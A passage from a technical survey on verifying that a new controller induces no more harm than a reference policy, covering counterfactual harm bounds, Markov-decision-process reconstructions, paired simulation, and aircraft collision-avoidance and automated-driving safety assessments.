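| Valve left alone | 0.30 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Old controller | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
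| Full shutdown | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The true value is at the bottom of the range for the old controller, because it fails only in the surge, where the new controller also fails. For shutdown, the true value is at the top, because shutdown and the new controller never fail in the same scenario.

With a limit of 0.05 on induced harm, the totals don't settle any of the three comparisons. With a limit of 0.02, the controller definitely fails against the old controller. With a limit of 0.10, it passes against any reference, because induced harm can't exceed total harm. The term 1 − r matters only when the reference is very bad. For example, if the reference causes harm on 97% of inputs, the controller can induce harm on at most the other 3%.

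### Comparing within groups of similar days

An analyst can often narrow the range by splitting the days into groups. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest possible bounds on the share of people whom a change of treatment makes worse off, given everything known about them beforehand. The calculation applies the bounds above within each group of similar cases and averages the results.

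Suppose the tank's site receives a thunderstorm warning on 10% of days, including every day with a voltage dip. On warning days, the new controller floods the tank with probability 0.3 and the untouched valve never does, so the induced harm on those days is exactly 0.3. On the other days, the controller is less likely to cause harm than the untouched valve, so the lower bound is zero. The lower bound for all days is therefore 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, up from 0 without the warning data.

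The upper bound is still 0.08, because the controller's surge floods might fall on days when the untouched valve would have been safe. If an upstream gauge also identifies every surge, the analyst can put those days in a third group, which has no induced harm because both policies always flood the tank in a surge. On the remaining days the new controller never causes harm. Both bounds then equal the true value of 0.03.

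The grouping must use information that neither policy influences. Supply voltage and inflow qualify, even if the site measures them during the day. The water level at noon depends on what the controller did that morning, so it can't be used.

Kallus considers both switching everyone to the new treatment and giving each group whichever treatment has the better average outcome for that group. At the tank, the second approach would leave the valve alone on warning days and use the new controller on all other days. Total harm would fall from 0.08 to 0.05, and induced harm relative to the untouched valve would fall to zero.

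With many measurements, each group may contain too few cases for reliable averages, so the analyst has to estimate how harm varies with the measurements. Kallus designs the method so that errors in these estimates widen the bounds but leave them valid. This is useful for a safety claim, because poor estimates then lead to an undecided verdict more often than a false pass.

### Reconstructing a run under another policy

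Grouping compares different days that look alike. Another approach takes one recorded run and tries to work out how it would have gone under the reference. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) introduces PCFTL (Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic), a logic for such questions.

An MDP gives only the probabilities of the possible next states. To reconstruct a run, Kazemi and Paoletti first turn it into a structural causal model with the equations

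sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ) and aₜ = π(sₜ).

Here sₜ is the state, aₜ the action, π the policy, and uₜ a random input that contains all the randomness in that step. The reconstruction follows the same steps as the earlier harm formula. The analyst uses the recorded run to narrow down the random inputs (abduction), replaces the policy from a chosen step onwards (action), and reruns the model with those inputs (prediction).

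The logic expresses the result in formulas such as

I@t. P≥0.9(φ),

which means that if the change of policy I had taken place t steps before the end of the recorded run, φ would have held with probability at least 0.9. For the tank, φ could be "the site stays dry until midnight" and I could be "leave the valve alone". With t = 0, the formula describes an ordinary forecast from the current state.

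The requirement φ can also cover steps after the recording ends, for which the model draws new random inputs. This matters when two policies have done equally well so far but left the system in different states. For example, a robot might have avoided every obstacle under both policies but be heading for a wall under only one.

PCFTL formulas concern a single recorded run. To estimate induced harm, an engineer could collect the runs in which the controller caused harm, compute the probability that the reference would have avoided the harm in each run, and average the results. Multiplying this average by the controller's total harm gives the induced harm.

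The model assumes that the random inputs at different steps are independent. A blocked drain that affects the tank for a whole week would violate this assumption unless the state included the blockage.

### Different equations with the same probabilities

The difficulty is that many equations f reproduce the same MDP. In the rainy-season model, a high water level leads to a flood within a week with probability 0.2 under the new controller and 0.5 if the valve is left alone. Suppose the water level was high under the new controller and the tank flooded. Would it also have flooded if the valve had been left alone?

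Let u be a random number between 0 and 1, and consider three ways to write the equations.

| Flood under the controller | Flood under the untouched valve | Would the untouched valve have flooded too? | Induced harm in that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| if u < 0.2 | if u < 0.5 | certainly | 0 |
| if u < 0.2 | if a second, independent number is below 0.5 | with probability 0.5 | 0.1 |
| if u < 0.2 | if u ≥ 0.5 | certainly not | 0.2 |

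All three match the MDP perfectly, so records of floods under one policy at a time cannot distinguish between them. Whoever writes the equations has to add an assumption to choose one.

Kazemi and Paoletti use a construction called the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag proposed in 2019. For each possible next state s, the model draws an independent random number Gₛ from the Gumbel distribution, by taking a uniform random number v between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log v). The next state is the one with the highest score

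log P(s | state, action) + Gₛ.

This procedure selects each state with exactly the probability the MDP gives it. Suppose the numbers are 0.1 for "normal" and 1.8 for "flood". Under the new controller, "normal" scores log(0.8) + 0.1 = −0.12 and "flood" scores log(0.2) + 1.8 = 0.19, so the tank floods. With the valve left alone, the same numbers give log(0.5) + 0.1 = −0.59 and log(0.5) + 1.8 = 1.11, so the tank also floods.

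In practice, the analyst knows the outcome but not the numbers. The usual solution is to draw many sets of numbers and discard every set that doesn't reproduce the recorded step. For this flood, the analyst would discard about four in five of the sets.

### Counterfactual stability

The appeal of the Gumbel-max model is a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred, and a different policy would have changed its probability from P(i) to P′(i). Then the outcome under that policy can't be some other j unless

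P′(j)/P(j) > P′(i)/P(i).

The outcome changes only if the new policy multiplies the probability of the alternative by a larger factor than the probability of what actually happened. Leaving the valve alone multiplies the probability of a flood by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the probability of a normal level by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This rules out a change from a flood to a normal level, so under the model the untouched valve would certainly have flooded the tank.

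Counterfactual stability is a generous assumption for measuring induced harm, though it seems reasonable. If a step has only two outcomes, harm and no harm, the assumption always puts induced harm at its lower bound, max(0, p − r), where p and r are the probabilities of harm under the controller and the reference. When the reference is more likely to cause harm, every input that leads to harm under the controller would also have done so under the reference, so induced harm is zero. When the reference is less likely to cause harm, every input that leads to harm under the reference also does so under the controller, which leaves p − r.

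Treating a whole day at the tank as one such step would give the new controller an induced harm of 0 against the untouched valve and 0.01 against shutdown, but the true values are 0.03 and 0.08. Stability is suited to comparing two policies that are affected by the same difficulties to different degrees, but the new controller also fails because of the voltage dip, which doesn't affect any of the references.

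Adding the voltage to the model's state solves this part of the problem. During a voltage dip, the new controller then floods with probability 1 and the untouched valve floods with probability 0, so the encoding no longer affects the result.

### Experiments on small grids

Kazemi and Paoletti tried the logic on a four-by-four grid, where a program has ten steps to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. With probability 0.1, the program makes a random move instead of the intended one. They recorded runs under a deliberately unsafe policy and reconstructed them under the best possible policy, using 100 runs at a time and repeating the procedure 1,000 times. The reconstructed runs succeeded clearly more often than the originals, but they succeeded less often when the policy changed one step later.

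They then tested two policies, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 200 steps, in four environments on six-by-six grids, with tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. A statistical test drew samples until it could decide whether each policy completes the task within 50 steps with probability at least 0.9. It confirmed this claim for the well-trained policy after 75 to 125 samples. When the other policy was substituted into the recorded runs, the test rejected the claim after 25 to 50 samples.

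These results show that the calculation is practical, at least for policies as far apart as these. They are much weaker evidence that the reconstructions are right. As a check, Kazemi and Paoletti averaged the reconstructed results over many recorded runs and found that they matched ordinary simulations of the substituted policy. This is a good test of the software, but every encoding that reproduces the MDP would pass it. In the flood example, all three sets of equations give the untouched valve a 0.5 probability of flooding when averaged over all the controller's runs, and they differ only in which of those runs would flood with the valve untouched.

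### Bounds over every compatible model

An analyst who doesn't want to choose an encoding can calculate the range of answers over all of them. The direct method would consider every way of assigning a next state to each combination of state and action, and even an MDP with ten states and two actions has 10²⁰ such assignments. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) proves that simple formulas give the same range, so it can be calculated efficiently.

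Suppose the recorded step had probability p, and the outcome of interest has probability r under the other policy. If the two policies lead to entirely different sets of next states, the probability of that outcome, given the recorded step, is between

max(0, r − (1 − p))/p and min(1, r/p).

These are the Fréchet bounds on the overlap b, divided by p. When the sets of next states overlap, the formulas also include two assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the imagined run, or make an outcome that could have occurred instead more likely.

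The Gumbel-max model can violate the second half of this assumption. In one of the paper's examples, a step from state 0 could have led to states 0, 1 or 2, and it led to 1. From state 1, the same step would normally lead to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Given what was observed, the Gumbel-max model changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Under stability and monotonicity, they stay at 0.4 and 0.6, because neither can rise and they must add up to 1. Without extra assumptions, each could be anything from 0 to 1.

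Lally and her co-authors used their bounds to choose actions that would have improved a recorded run even under the least favourable compatible model, and compared these with the actions the Gumbel-max model recommends. The table gives the average reward in the least favourable case over 100 recorded runs.

| Environment | Actions chosen from the bounds | Actions chosen from Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
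| Grid world, fairly predictable | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, very random | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 |
| Sepsis treatment | 1,660 | −85 |
| Aircraft navigation | −99 | −221 |

The direction of this result was expected because the first set of actions was designed for this test. The size of the gap is more informative, especially for sepsis, where relying on one encoding turns a good result into a loss. The formulas were also 4 to 251 times faster to compute than the Gumbel-max model, which requires many random draws.

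The average width of the bounds was 0.08 in the predictable grid world and 0.55 in the random one. Dropping both assumptions widened them only to 0.10 and 0.65, but stability can matter much more in a particular step. For the flood at the high water level, the bounds with stability coincide, showing that the untouched valve would certainly have flooded. Without stability, they run from 0 to 1. Lally and colleagues provide formulas for both cases, and a verifier checking a limit on induced harm should normally use the version without stability.

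### More data narrows only part of the range

The bounds above assume that the MDP's probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) instead estimates them from recorded runs, with a margin of error for each. If the margins contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the resulting counterfactual bounds hold with at least 90% confidence.

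A test in the predictable grid world estimated how well a good policy would do, using runs recorded under a worse one. The good policy's true average reward is 333.

| Runs used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 |

Most of the range would remain even if the probabilities were known exactly, because different equations are compatible with the same probabilities. Recording more runs of the same kind can't reduce this part of the range.

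The later paper also estimates the smallest number of actions that would have had to change for a better result. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have kept most of the reconstructed runs out of the fire, but none would have reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% would have reached the goal. Lally and colleagues find that the Gumbel-max model often underestimates the number of changes needed, so an accident investigator who relied on it could recommend changing too few actions.

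### When harm comes in degrees

For outcomes measured on a scale, such as a patient's health or the cost of flood damage, the overlap becomes a correlation. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Wu and Shi, estimates how often an action gives a worse outcome than a reference action. The paper links the two outcomes with a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. With the Gaussian copula that they use, and normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

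Φ((m′ − m)/σ), where σ = √(s² + s′² − 2ρss′).

The symbols mean the following:

- m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the action, where higher outcomes are better.
- m′ and s′ are the same quantities under the reference action.
- ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes for the same individual.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

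The formula holds because the difference between the two outcomes is itself normal, with mean m − m′ and standard deviation σ, and harm occurs when this difference is negative.

Suppose the action is better by 1 on average, and both standard deviations are 2. With no correlation, σ = √8 ≈ 2.83, and the harm rate is Φ(−0.35) ≈ 0.36. With a correlation of 0.9, σ = √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and the harm rate is Φ(−1.12) ≈ 0.13.

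| Correlation | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0 |

An experiment can measure the means and standard deviations, but not the correlation. Li, Wu and Shi therefore recommend trying a range of correlations and reporting how much the result changes.

Even that range can be too narrow, because the Gaussian copula is also an assumption. Other ways of linking the same two normal distributions allow a harm rate close to 0.80. In the extreme case, about 80% of individuals lose a tiny amount and the other 20% gain about 5 each, for an average gain of 1. For losses this small, limiting the expected size of the harm would be more sensible than limiting how often it occurs.

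### Learning to avoid harm

Li, Wu and Shi use the harm rate to train policies. They subtract a penalty, β times the estimated harm rate, from each recorded outcome and then apply a standard learning method to the adjusted data. In their introductory example, four patients each need two treatments. Giving everyone surgery both times produces a total outcome of 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using medication for the second treatment lowers the total only to 29 and halves the harm rate.

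In a simulation with simple linear equations, a policy trained without the penalty had an average outcome of 2.30 and an average harm of 0.126. A penalty of 0.1 reduced the harm to 0.070 and lowered the outcome only slightly, to 2.26. With a penalty of 0.5, the harm was 0.043 and the outcome was 1.71. Raising the penalty to 0.9 did not reduce the harm further, but the outcome fell to 0.98, below the 1.55 from random choices.

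The simulation is an easy test for the method. The random part of each outcome was the same whichever action the policy chose, so the true correlation was 1, and the method was run with ρ set to 1. It therefore used the correct value of the one parameter that can't be estimated from real data.

They also applied it to records of HIV treatment for 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months. The policies chose among four groups of drug combinations, one of which was the reference.

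| Penalty | Outcome | Harm rate with ρ = 0 | Harm rate with ρ = 0.5 | Harm rate with ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 5.3 to 5.7 | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 5.1 to 5.2 | 0.081 | 0.109 | 0.113 |
| 7 | 4.9 to 5.1 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.077 |

The paper says harm falls by about 70% for penalties above 3. In the table, the reduction ranges from 58% to 76%, while the outcome falls by 13% to 19%. The penalised policies do well at all three correlations, but the first row is puzzling because the formula generally gives a different harm rate for each correlation, even when the policy stays the same. The harm rates are the method's own estimates, since the data contain only one outcome for each treatment decision.

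### Should an unobservable quantity guide a decision?

Some statisticians oppose basing any decision on induced harm. Dawid and Senn, who defend the rule of choosing the treatment with the better average effect, argue that a decision-maker needs only the distribution of outcomes under each option for people with the same measured characteristics. No experiment could check how the two distributions are linked. Under a limit of 0.05 on induced harm, the controller would pass at one of the two imaginary sites described earlier and fail at the other, even though the sites' records would always be identical.

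Sarvet and Stensrud, who write about harm in medicine, distinguish the counterfactual definition of harm from one based on interventions, which counts a treatment as harmful for a group of similar patients if their average outcome is worse with it than without it. An experiment can test this for any group that doctors can identify. Under this definition, the new tank controller would be harmful on days with a thunderstorm warning but beneficial overall.

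Mueller and Pearl reply that data constrain the counterfactual quantity, sometimes tightly. Records of what people chose for themselves can add information that a randomised experiment lacks.

In the tank example, suppose a trial that assigns policies to days at random gives the usual flood rates of 0.08 for the new controller and 0.30 for the untouched valve. Outside the trial, the operators choose a policy each morning. They leave the valve alone on 3% of days, and the tank never floods on those days. They use the new controller on the other 97%, and the floods on those days amount to 5% of all days. According to the trial, however, the new controller would flood the tank on 8% of all days if it always ran. The remaining 3% must come from the days when the operators left the valve alone, so the new controller would have flooded the tank on every one of them. Induced harm is therefore at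 least 0.03, whereas the lower bound from the trial alone is zero.

The operators may have noticed the lights flickering and expected a voltage dip. The argument works even if nobody recorded that. But it requires that the mix of conditions be the same in both periods and that the operators' choice affect flooding only through the policy they choose.

The reply refutes the view that no evidence can bear on induced harm, but it doesn't justify a precise estimate that depends on an assumed correlation or a Gumbel-max model. The disagreement also depends on what causes the variation in outcomes. If a hidden allergy determines who dies from a drug, the induced harm is a fact about particular people, whom a future test might identify. If the outcome is pure chance for every patient, no measurement can show who would have survived without the drug.

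### Which claims survive

The total-harm claim isn't affected by this dispute, because each of its probabilities can be measured separately.

Totals alone can refute the every-run claim, but they can confirm it only in extreme cases, such as when a controller never causes harm. A controller with more total harm than the reference must have caused harm in some runs where the reference would not have. The new controller's 0.08 against the old one's 0.05 is therefore enough to refute the claim, even if nobody knows about the voltage dip.

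A proof from a product of the two systems relies instead on equations for how water, valves and software behave, which engineers can test one at a time. The conclusion that the untouched valve would have kept the site dry is then as credible as any other prediction from the model. Engineers also have an advantage over doctors, because they can run both policies on the same input in a simulator.

A claim that induced harm is within a limit is settled when the whole range of possible values is on one side of that limit. If the range includes the limit, the claim is undecided, and a verifier who adds an assumption to settle it should state the verdict as conditional on that assumption. Finding a measurement that narrows the range is usually better. At the tank, a verifier with logs of the supply voltage and the inflow could identify every dip and surge. The upper and lower bounds would then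 both equal the true induced harm for all three references, without any assumption about correlation or stability.

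## Comparing by simulation and logged data, in aircraft and cars

A simulator can run two policies under the same conditions, which removes the main obstacle to measuring induced harm. In a paired simulation, the analyst draws one exogenous input at random, runs the controller and the reference on it, records which of them caused harm, and repeats this with a new input. The share of pairs in which only the controller caused harm directly estimates induced harm, with no assumption about how the two outcomes are linked.

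The shared input usually comes from a random seed, a number from which the computer generates a sequence of random draws. Using one seed for both policies doesn't always give them the same input. If the new controller makes an extra random draw in the morning, every later draw shifts by one place, and the two tanks get different weather for the rest of the day. To prevent this, the engineer can give the weather, the power supply and each policy separate seeds.

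### What pairing saves

Pairing often makes the estimate of the difference in total harm more precise as well. Let C be 1 if the controller causes harm and 0 if it doesn't, and define R in the same way for the reference. The variance of the difference is

Var(C − R) = Var(C) + Var(R) − 2 Cov(C, R),

where the covariance, Cov(C, R), is positive if the two tend to fail on the same inputs. In separate runs it is zero. In paired runs, the formula becomes

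Var(C − R) = induced harm + prevented harm − (difference in total harm)².

When the tank's new controller is compared with the old one, the variance of the difference in outcomes is 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.1211 for separate runs and 0.03 + 0 − 0.03² = 0.0291 for paired runs.

| Reference | Variance, separate runs | Variance, paired runs | Separate divided by paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 0.1211 | 0.0291 | 4.2 |
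| Valve left alone | 0.2836 | 0.2316 | 1.2 |
| Full shutdown | 0.1387 | 0.1499 | 0.9 |

The number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance. To estimate the difference from the old controller with a standard error of 0.005, the analyst needs about 4,800 separate runs of each policy but only about 1,200 pairs. Pairing needs far fewer runs here because both controllers flood the site in a surge, and those floods cancel in the difference. The new controller and the untouched valve have different results on 28% of days, so pairing helps less. Shutdown and the new controller never fail on the same day, which makes pairing slightly worse than separate runs for estimating the difference. The analyst still needs pairs to measure induced harm.

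Only the pairs with different results are evidence about the total-harm claim. McNemar's test assumes that if two policies were equally harmful, each such pair would be equally likely to favor either one. In the comparison with the old controller, the new one does worse in every pair that differs. If the two were equally harmful, the new one would do worse in five out of five such pairs with probability 1/32, or about 3%. Collecting five takes 167 simulated days on average.

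### When no induced harm appears

Suppose a simulation of n pairs shows no induced harm at all. If the true induced harm is x, this happens with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 0.05 and solving for x gives approximately

x = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With 95% confidence, the induced harm is therefore at most 3/n. A bound of 1 in 100 takes 300 pairs, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. If one case of induced harm turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the analyst needs some 47,000 pairs to get back to 1 in 10,000. That one case also refutes the every-run claim, which no number of clean runs could have proved.

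The bound applies only to the inputs that the simulator generates. If whoever built the simulator overlooked the supply voltage, 30,000 simulated days will contain no voltage dip, and the tank's new controller will look harmless compared with leaving the valve alone.

Statistical model checking draws runs until a statistical test can decide whether a requirement holds with at least, or at most, a given probability, so the number of runs isn't fixed in advance. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) applies this method to relational requirements. For induced harm, each sample is a pair of runs.

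One well-known test of this kind keeps a running score that starts at zero. Suppose the site wants to know whether the new controller's induced harm against the untouched valve is at most 0.01 or at least 0.02, with a 5% risk of error either way. Each pair with induced harm adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.69 to the score, and any other pair subtracts ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.010. The test rejects the controller if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and accepts it at −2.94. Since the true value is 0.03, rejection takes about 270 pairs on average. A controller that never induced harm would pass after 291 pairs.

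Sampling needs a probability for every event, so it can't cover every way the upstream factory might behave. The analyst has to replace the factory's open choices with a specific model, and the result holds only for that model.

### Working from the old policy's log

Sometimes there is no simulator, only a log of what happened under the existing policy. Researchers have developed two main ways to design a new policy from such a log and guarantee, at a stated confidence level, that it is no worse than the existing one.

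High-confidence policy improvement, introduced by Thomas and colleagues, estimates a proposed policy's harm by reweighting logged data from the old policy. Suppose the old policy opened the valve wide with probability 0.1 each day and otherwise left it alone, and the proposed policy always opens it wide. The analyst gives each day on which the old policy opened the valve a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and every other day a weight of 0. The weighted average of harm estimates the harm under the proposed policy. The analyst also calculates a margin of error, and the site adopts the proposed policy only if the upper end of the range is below the harm under the old policy.

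This works well for one decision a day. With 24 hourly decisions, the weights multiply, and only one day in 10²⁴ would match the proposed policy at every hour. If the old controller never acts at random, its log has no examples of other behaviour, so the method can't evaluate a controller that acts differently.

The second approach is safe policy improvement, described earlier for a known model, but with an MDP estimated from the log. In the form given in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), the guarantee has two parameters, an admissible loss ζ and an error probability δ:

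P(V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where V is the policy's true average performance. The new policy may therefore be slightly worse than the old one, and with probability δ it may be much worse.

A widely used version, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), counts how often the log contains each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the action keeps its probability under the old policy. The algorithm gives the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions. Like the one-step filter described earlier, SPIBB falls back on the reference, but it does so when data is lacking rather than when a risk is predicted.

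The guarantee requires a great deal of data, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges. A rough calculation shows why. Take a tank model with 1,000 states and two actions, and suppose we want all 2,000 estimated flood probabilities to be within 0.01 of the truth, with 95% confidence. By a standard inequality for averages, each combination needs

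ln(2 × 2,000/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 56,000

records. At one record a minute, that takes more than 200 years, even if the records are spread evenly.

Engineers therefore tend to use a much lower threshold, which can be dangerous when harm is rare. Suppose the log contains 50 cases of opening the valve halfway at a high water level, none followed by a flood. With a threshold of 50, the algorithm treats these cases as enough data and estimates the flood probability as zero. By the 3/n rule, the true probability could be as high as 0.06. A high threshold avoids this mistake, but it also makes the new policy the same as the old one wherever the log has too few cases.

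Recent work mostly refines when to fall back on the baseline policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the learning program leave cases it can't settle to the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the idea to language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. It uses more than one answer only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement is positive.

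The second paper's "no-harm guarantee" is easy to misread because the theorem concerns average value and holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. All of these guarantees resemble the total-harm claim, and none limits induced harm.

### The risk ratio in aviation

Aviation has compared its safety systems by simulation for decades because collisions are too rare to wait for. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours for jet airliners. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so by the 3/n rule they would have to fly for 26 years without a collision to show that the rate is no higher than that.

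Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision seems imminent, advises the pilots to climb, descend or level off. Analysts usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events is an actual collision.

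The main measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it).

The reference is an inaction policy, which makes sense here because the pilots keep flying the aircraft. Chludzinski (1999) calls what would have happened without TCAS the planned encounter. Comparing each simulated encounter with its planned version shows whether TCAS failed to resolve a near collision that would have happened anyway, or induced one. Dividing the probability of each outcome by the risk without TCAS gives the unresolved and induced risk ratios, which add up to the total risk ratio. For the tank's new controller compared with the untouched valve, the total is 0.08/0.30 = 27%, made up of 17% unresolved and 10% induced.

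Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters between pairs of aircraft, drawn from a statistical model based on nine months of American radar data. To save time, they used importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. Both aircraft in the table below carry version 7.1.

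| Pilots' behaviour | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the advice | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One follows it, the other ignores it | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

TCAS therefore fails the every-run claim but passes the total-harm claim by a wide margin. When both pilots comply with its advice, it removes more than 98% of the risk. When one pilot doesn't, the risk that TCAS itself induces is about 14 times as large as when both do. This happened in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advice.

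The results also depend on the traffic, even though each comparison tests both policies in the same environment. With version 7.0 and one pilot ignoring the advice, the risk ratio was 9.85% in the American encounter model but 23.1% in an older European one. Espindle and his co-authors attribute much of the difference to climbing and descending aircraft, whose altitude is harder for TCAS to predict. Between 60% and 75% of aircraft in the American encounters were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones.

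### Replacing one system with another

Deciding whether to upgrade requires a different reference, the old version. Espindle and colleagues also counted the encounters in which only one of the two versions led to a near collision. When one pilot ignores the advice, version 7.1 prevents 187 near collisions per billion flight hours that 7.0 would have allowed. Their table lists 6.3 that 7.1 induces and 7.0 would have avoided. But according to their text, 7.1 prevents only 3.7 times as many as it induces, which would mean it induces about 50.

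The two figures for induced harm can be checked with the identity from the first section, in which the difference in total harm equals prevented harm minus induced harm. The total rates are 5,000 near collisions per billion flight hours for version 7.0 and 4,860 for 7.1, a difference of 140. The identity gives 137 with 50 induced near collisions and 181 with 6.3, so the text's figure of 50 is probably right and the table's 6.3 wrong. The upgrade is still the better choice, but it induces more near collisions than the table suggests.

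The newer system, ACAS X, replaces TCAS's hand-written rules with a table of costs calculated from a Markov decision process. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on the system for the US aviation authority. ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS 7.1, depending on the set of encounters, and issued about half as many alerts.

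EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) reached broadly similar conclusions. It compared ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, with TCAS 7.1 on the same encounters, equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. ACAS Xa reduced the risk by 16% to 24% when pilots followed the advice and by about 47% when one pilot didn't. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. TCAS did slightly better when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system and flew between 5,000 and 13,500 feet.

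The analysts used McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes and aimed for 95% confidence. They tested for a difference only in the direction already seen in the results, so two equally safe systems would appear to differ 10% of the time, twice the nominal 5%.

The European criteria combine two of the claims used here. The total risk ratio should fall by at least 5%, and the induced and unresolved parts should not rise. However, induced risk is still measured relative to flying without any system. Suppose TCAS induces near collisions in one kind of encounter and ACAS Xa induces them in another that is equally common. The induced risk ratio would stay the same, although every near collision induced by ACAS Xa would be new to an airline that switched from TCAS. Only a direct comparison, like the one for version 7.1, would show this.

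EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa and monitoring it in service. The simulations covered the logic that chooses the advice, but the tests of the tracking software used only tens of thousands of flight hours. Two tracking faults in TCAS equipment had recently taken more than a year to find and correct. By the time EUROCONTROL published its *ACAS Guide* (2025), the European rules included both ACAS Xa and TCAS, and FlightGlobal reports that large aircraft may carry either.

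### Searching for encounters where only the new system fails

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare induced harm. Lee and colleagues developed differential adaptive stress testing to search for it directly. Two simulators run side by side, one with the new system and one with the old, and a learning program chooses the random seeds for both. At the end of each pair of runs, its score consists of

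- a bonus if the new system has a near collision, or otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft,
- a penalty of the same size as the bonus if the old system has a near collision, or otherwise a reward equal to the closest distance, and
- the logarithms of the probabilities of both runs, so that likely encounters score higher than freakish ones.

The program tries sequences of seeds without access to the internals of either system. It builds a tree of the results and spends more time on the promising branches.

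Lee and his co-authors searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. They found 28 runs, from ten starting positions, in which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS didn't. They found 39 runs, from 22 starting positions, in which TCAS had a near collision and ACAS X didn't. They find it somewhat reassuring that the second number is larger, which agrees with ordinary sampling. But the search is designed to find failures and returns up to ten related runs per starting position, so the counts don't measure how often either system would fail in flight.

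The individual encounters are more useful. In one, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both crews early enough, but ACAS X waited longer and the aircraft couldn't level off in time. This waiting led to a near collision here, but it is also part of why ACAS X issues fewer unnecessary alerts, which is one of its main advantages. In an encounter that only ACAS X resolved, TCAS reversed its advice and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before coming too close.

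Once the two systems act differently, the same seed can produce different pilot manoeuvres in the two simulators. The search may therefore report a failure that depends on a pilot turning towards the other aircraft in only one of the two runs. Before blaming the new system, an engineer should replay the case with the same intended manoeuvres in both simulators. A failure may still exist even if the search finds none.

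### The competent and careful driver

For cars, the usual reference is a human driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, requires them to cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that, under the regulation's guidance, a collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive driver avoids it, and that the simulations cover three types of scenario. The automated car must avoid every collision that the simulated driver avoids, which is the every-run claim limited to a list of scenarios.

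*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the regulation's two reference drivers. The first is a reaction-time model from Japan. When another car cuts in, the model driver starts assessing the risk once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The assessment takes 0.4 seconds, and the driver takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

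If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the model driver closes the gap by 11.5 metres before braking, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres under full braking. The crash is therefore preventable if the gap was more than about 21 metres. A driver who reacted half a second later would need 26 metres. An automated car that crashes after a cut-in at 23 metres fails the regulation's test, but it would pass if the test used the driver with the slower reaction.

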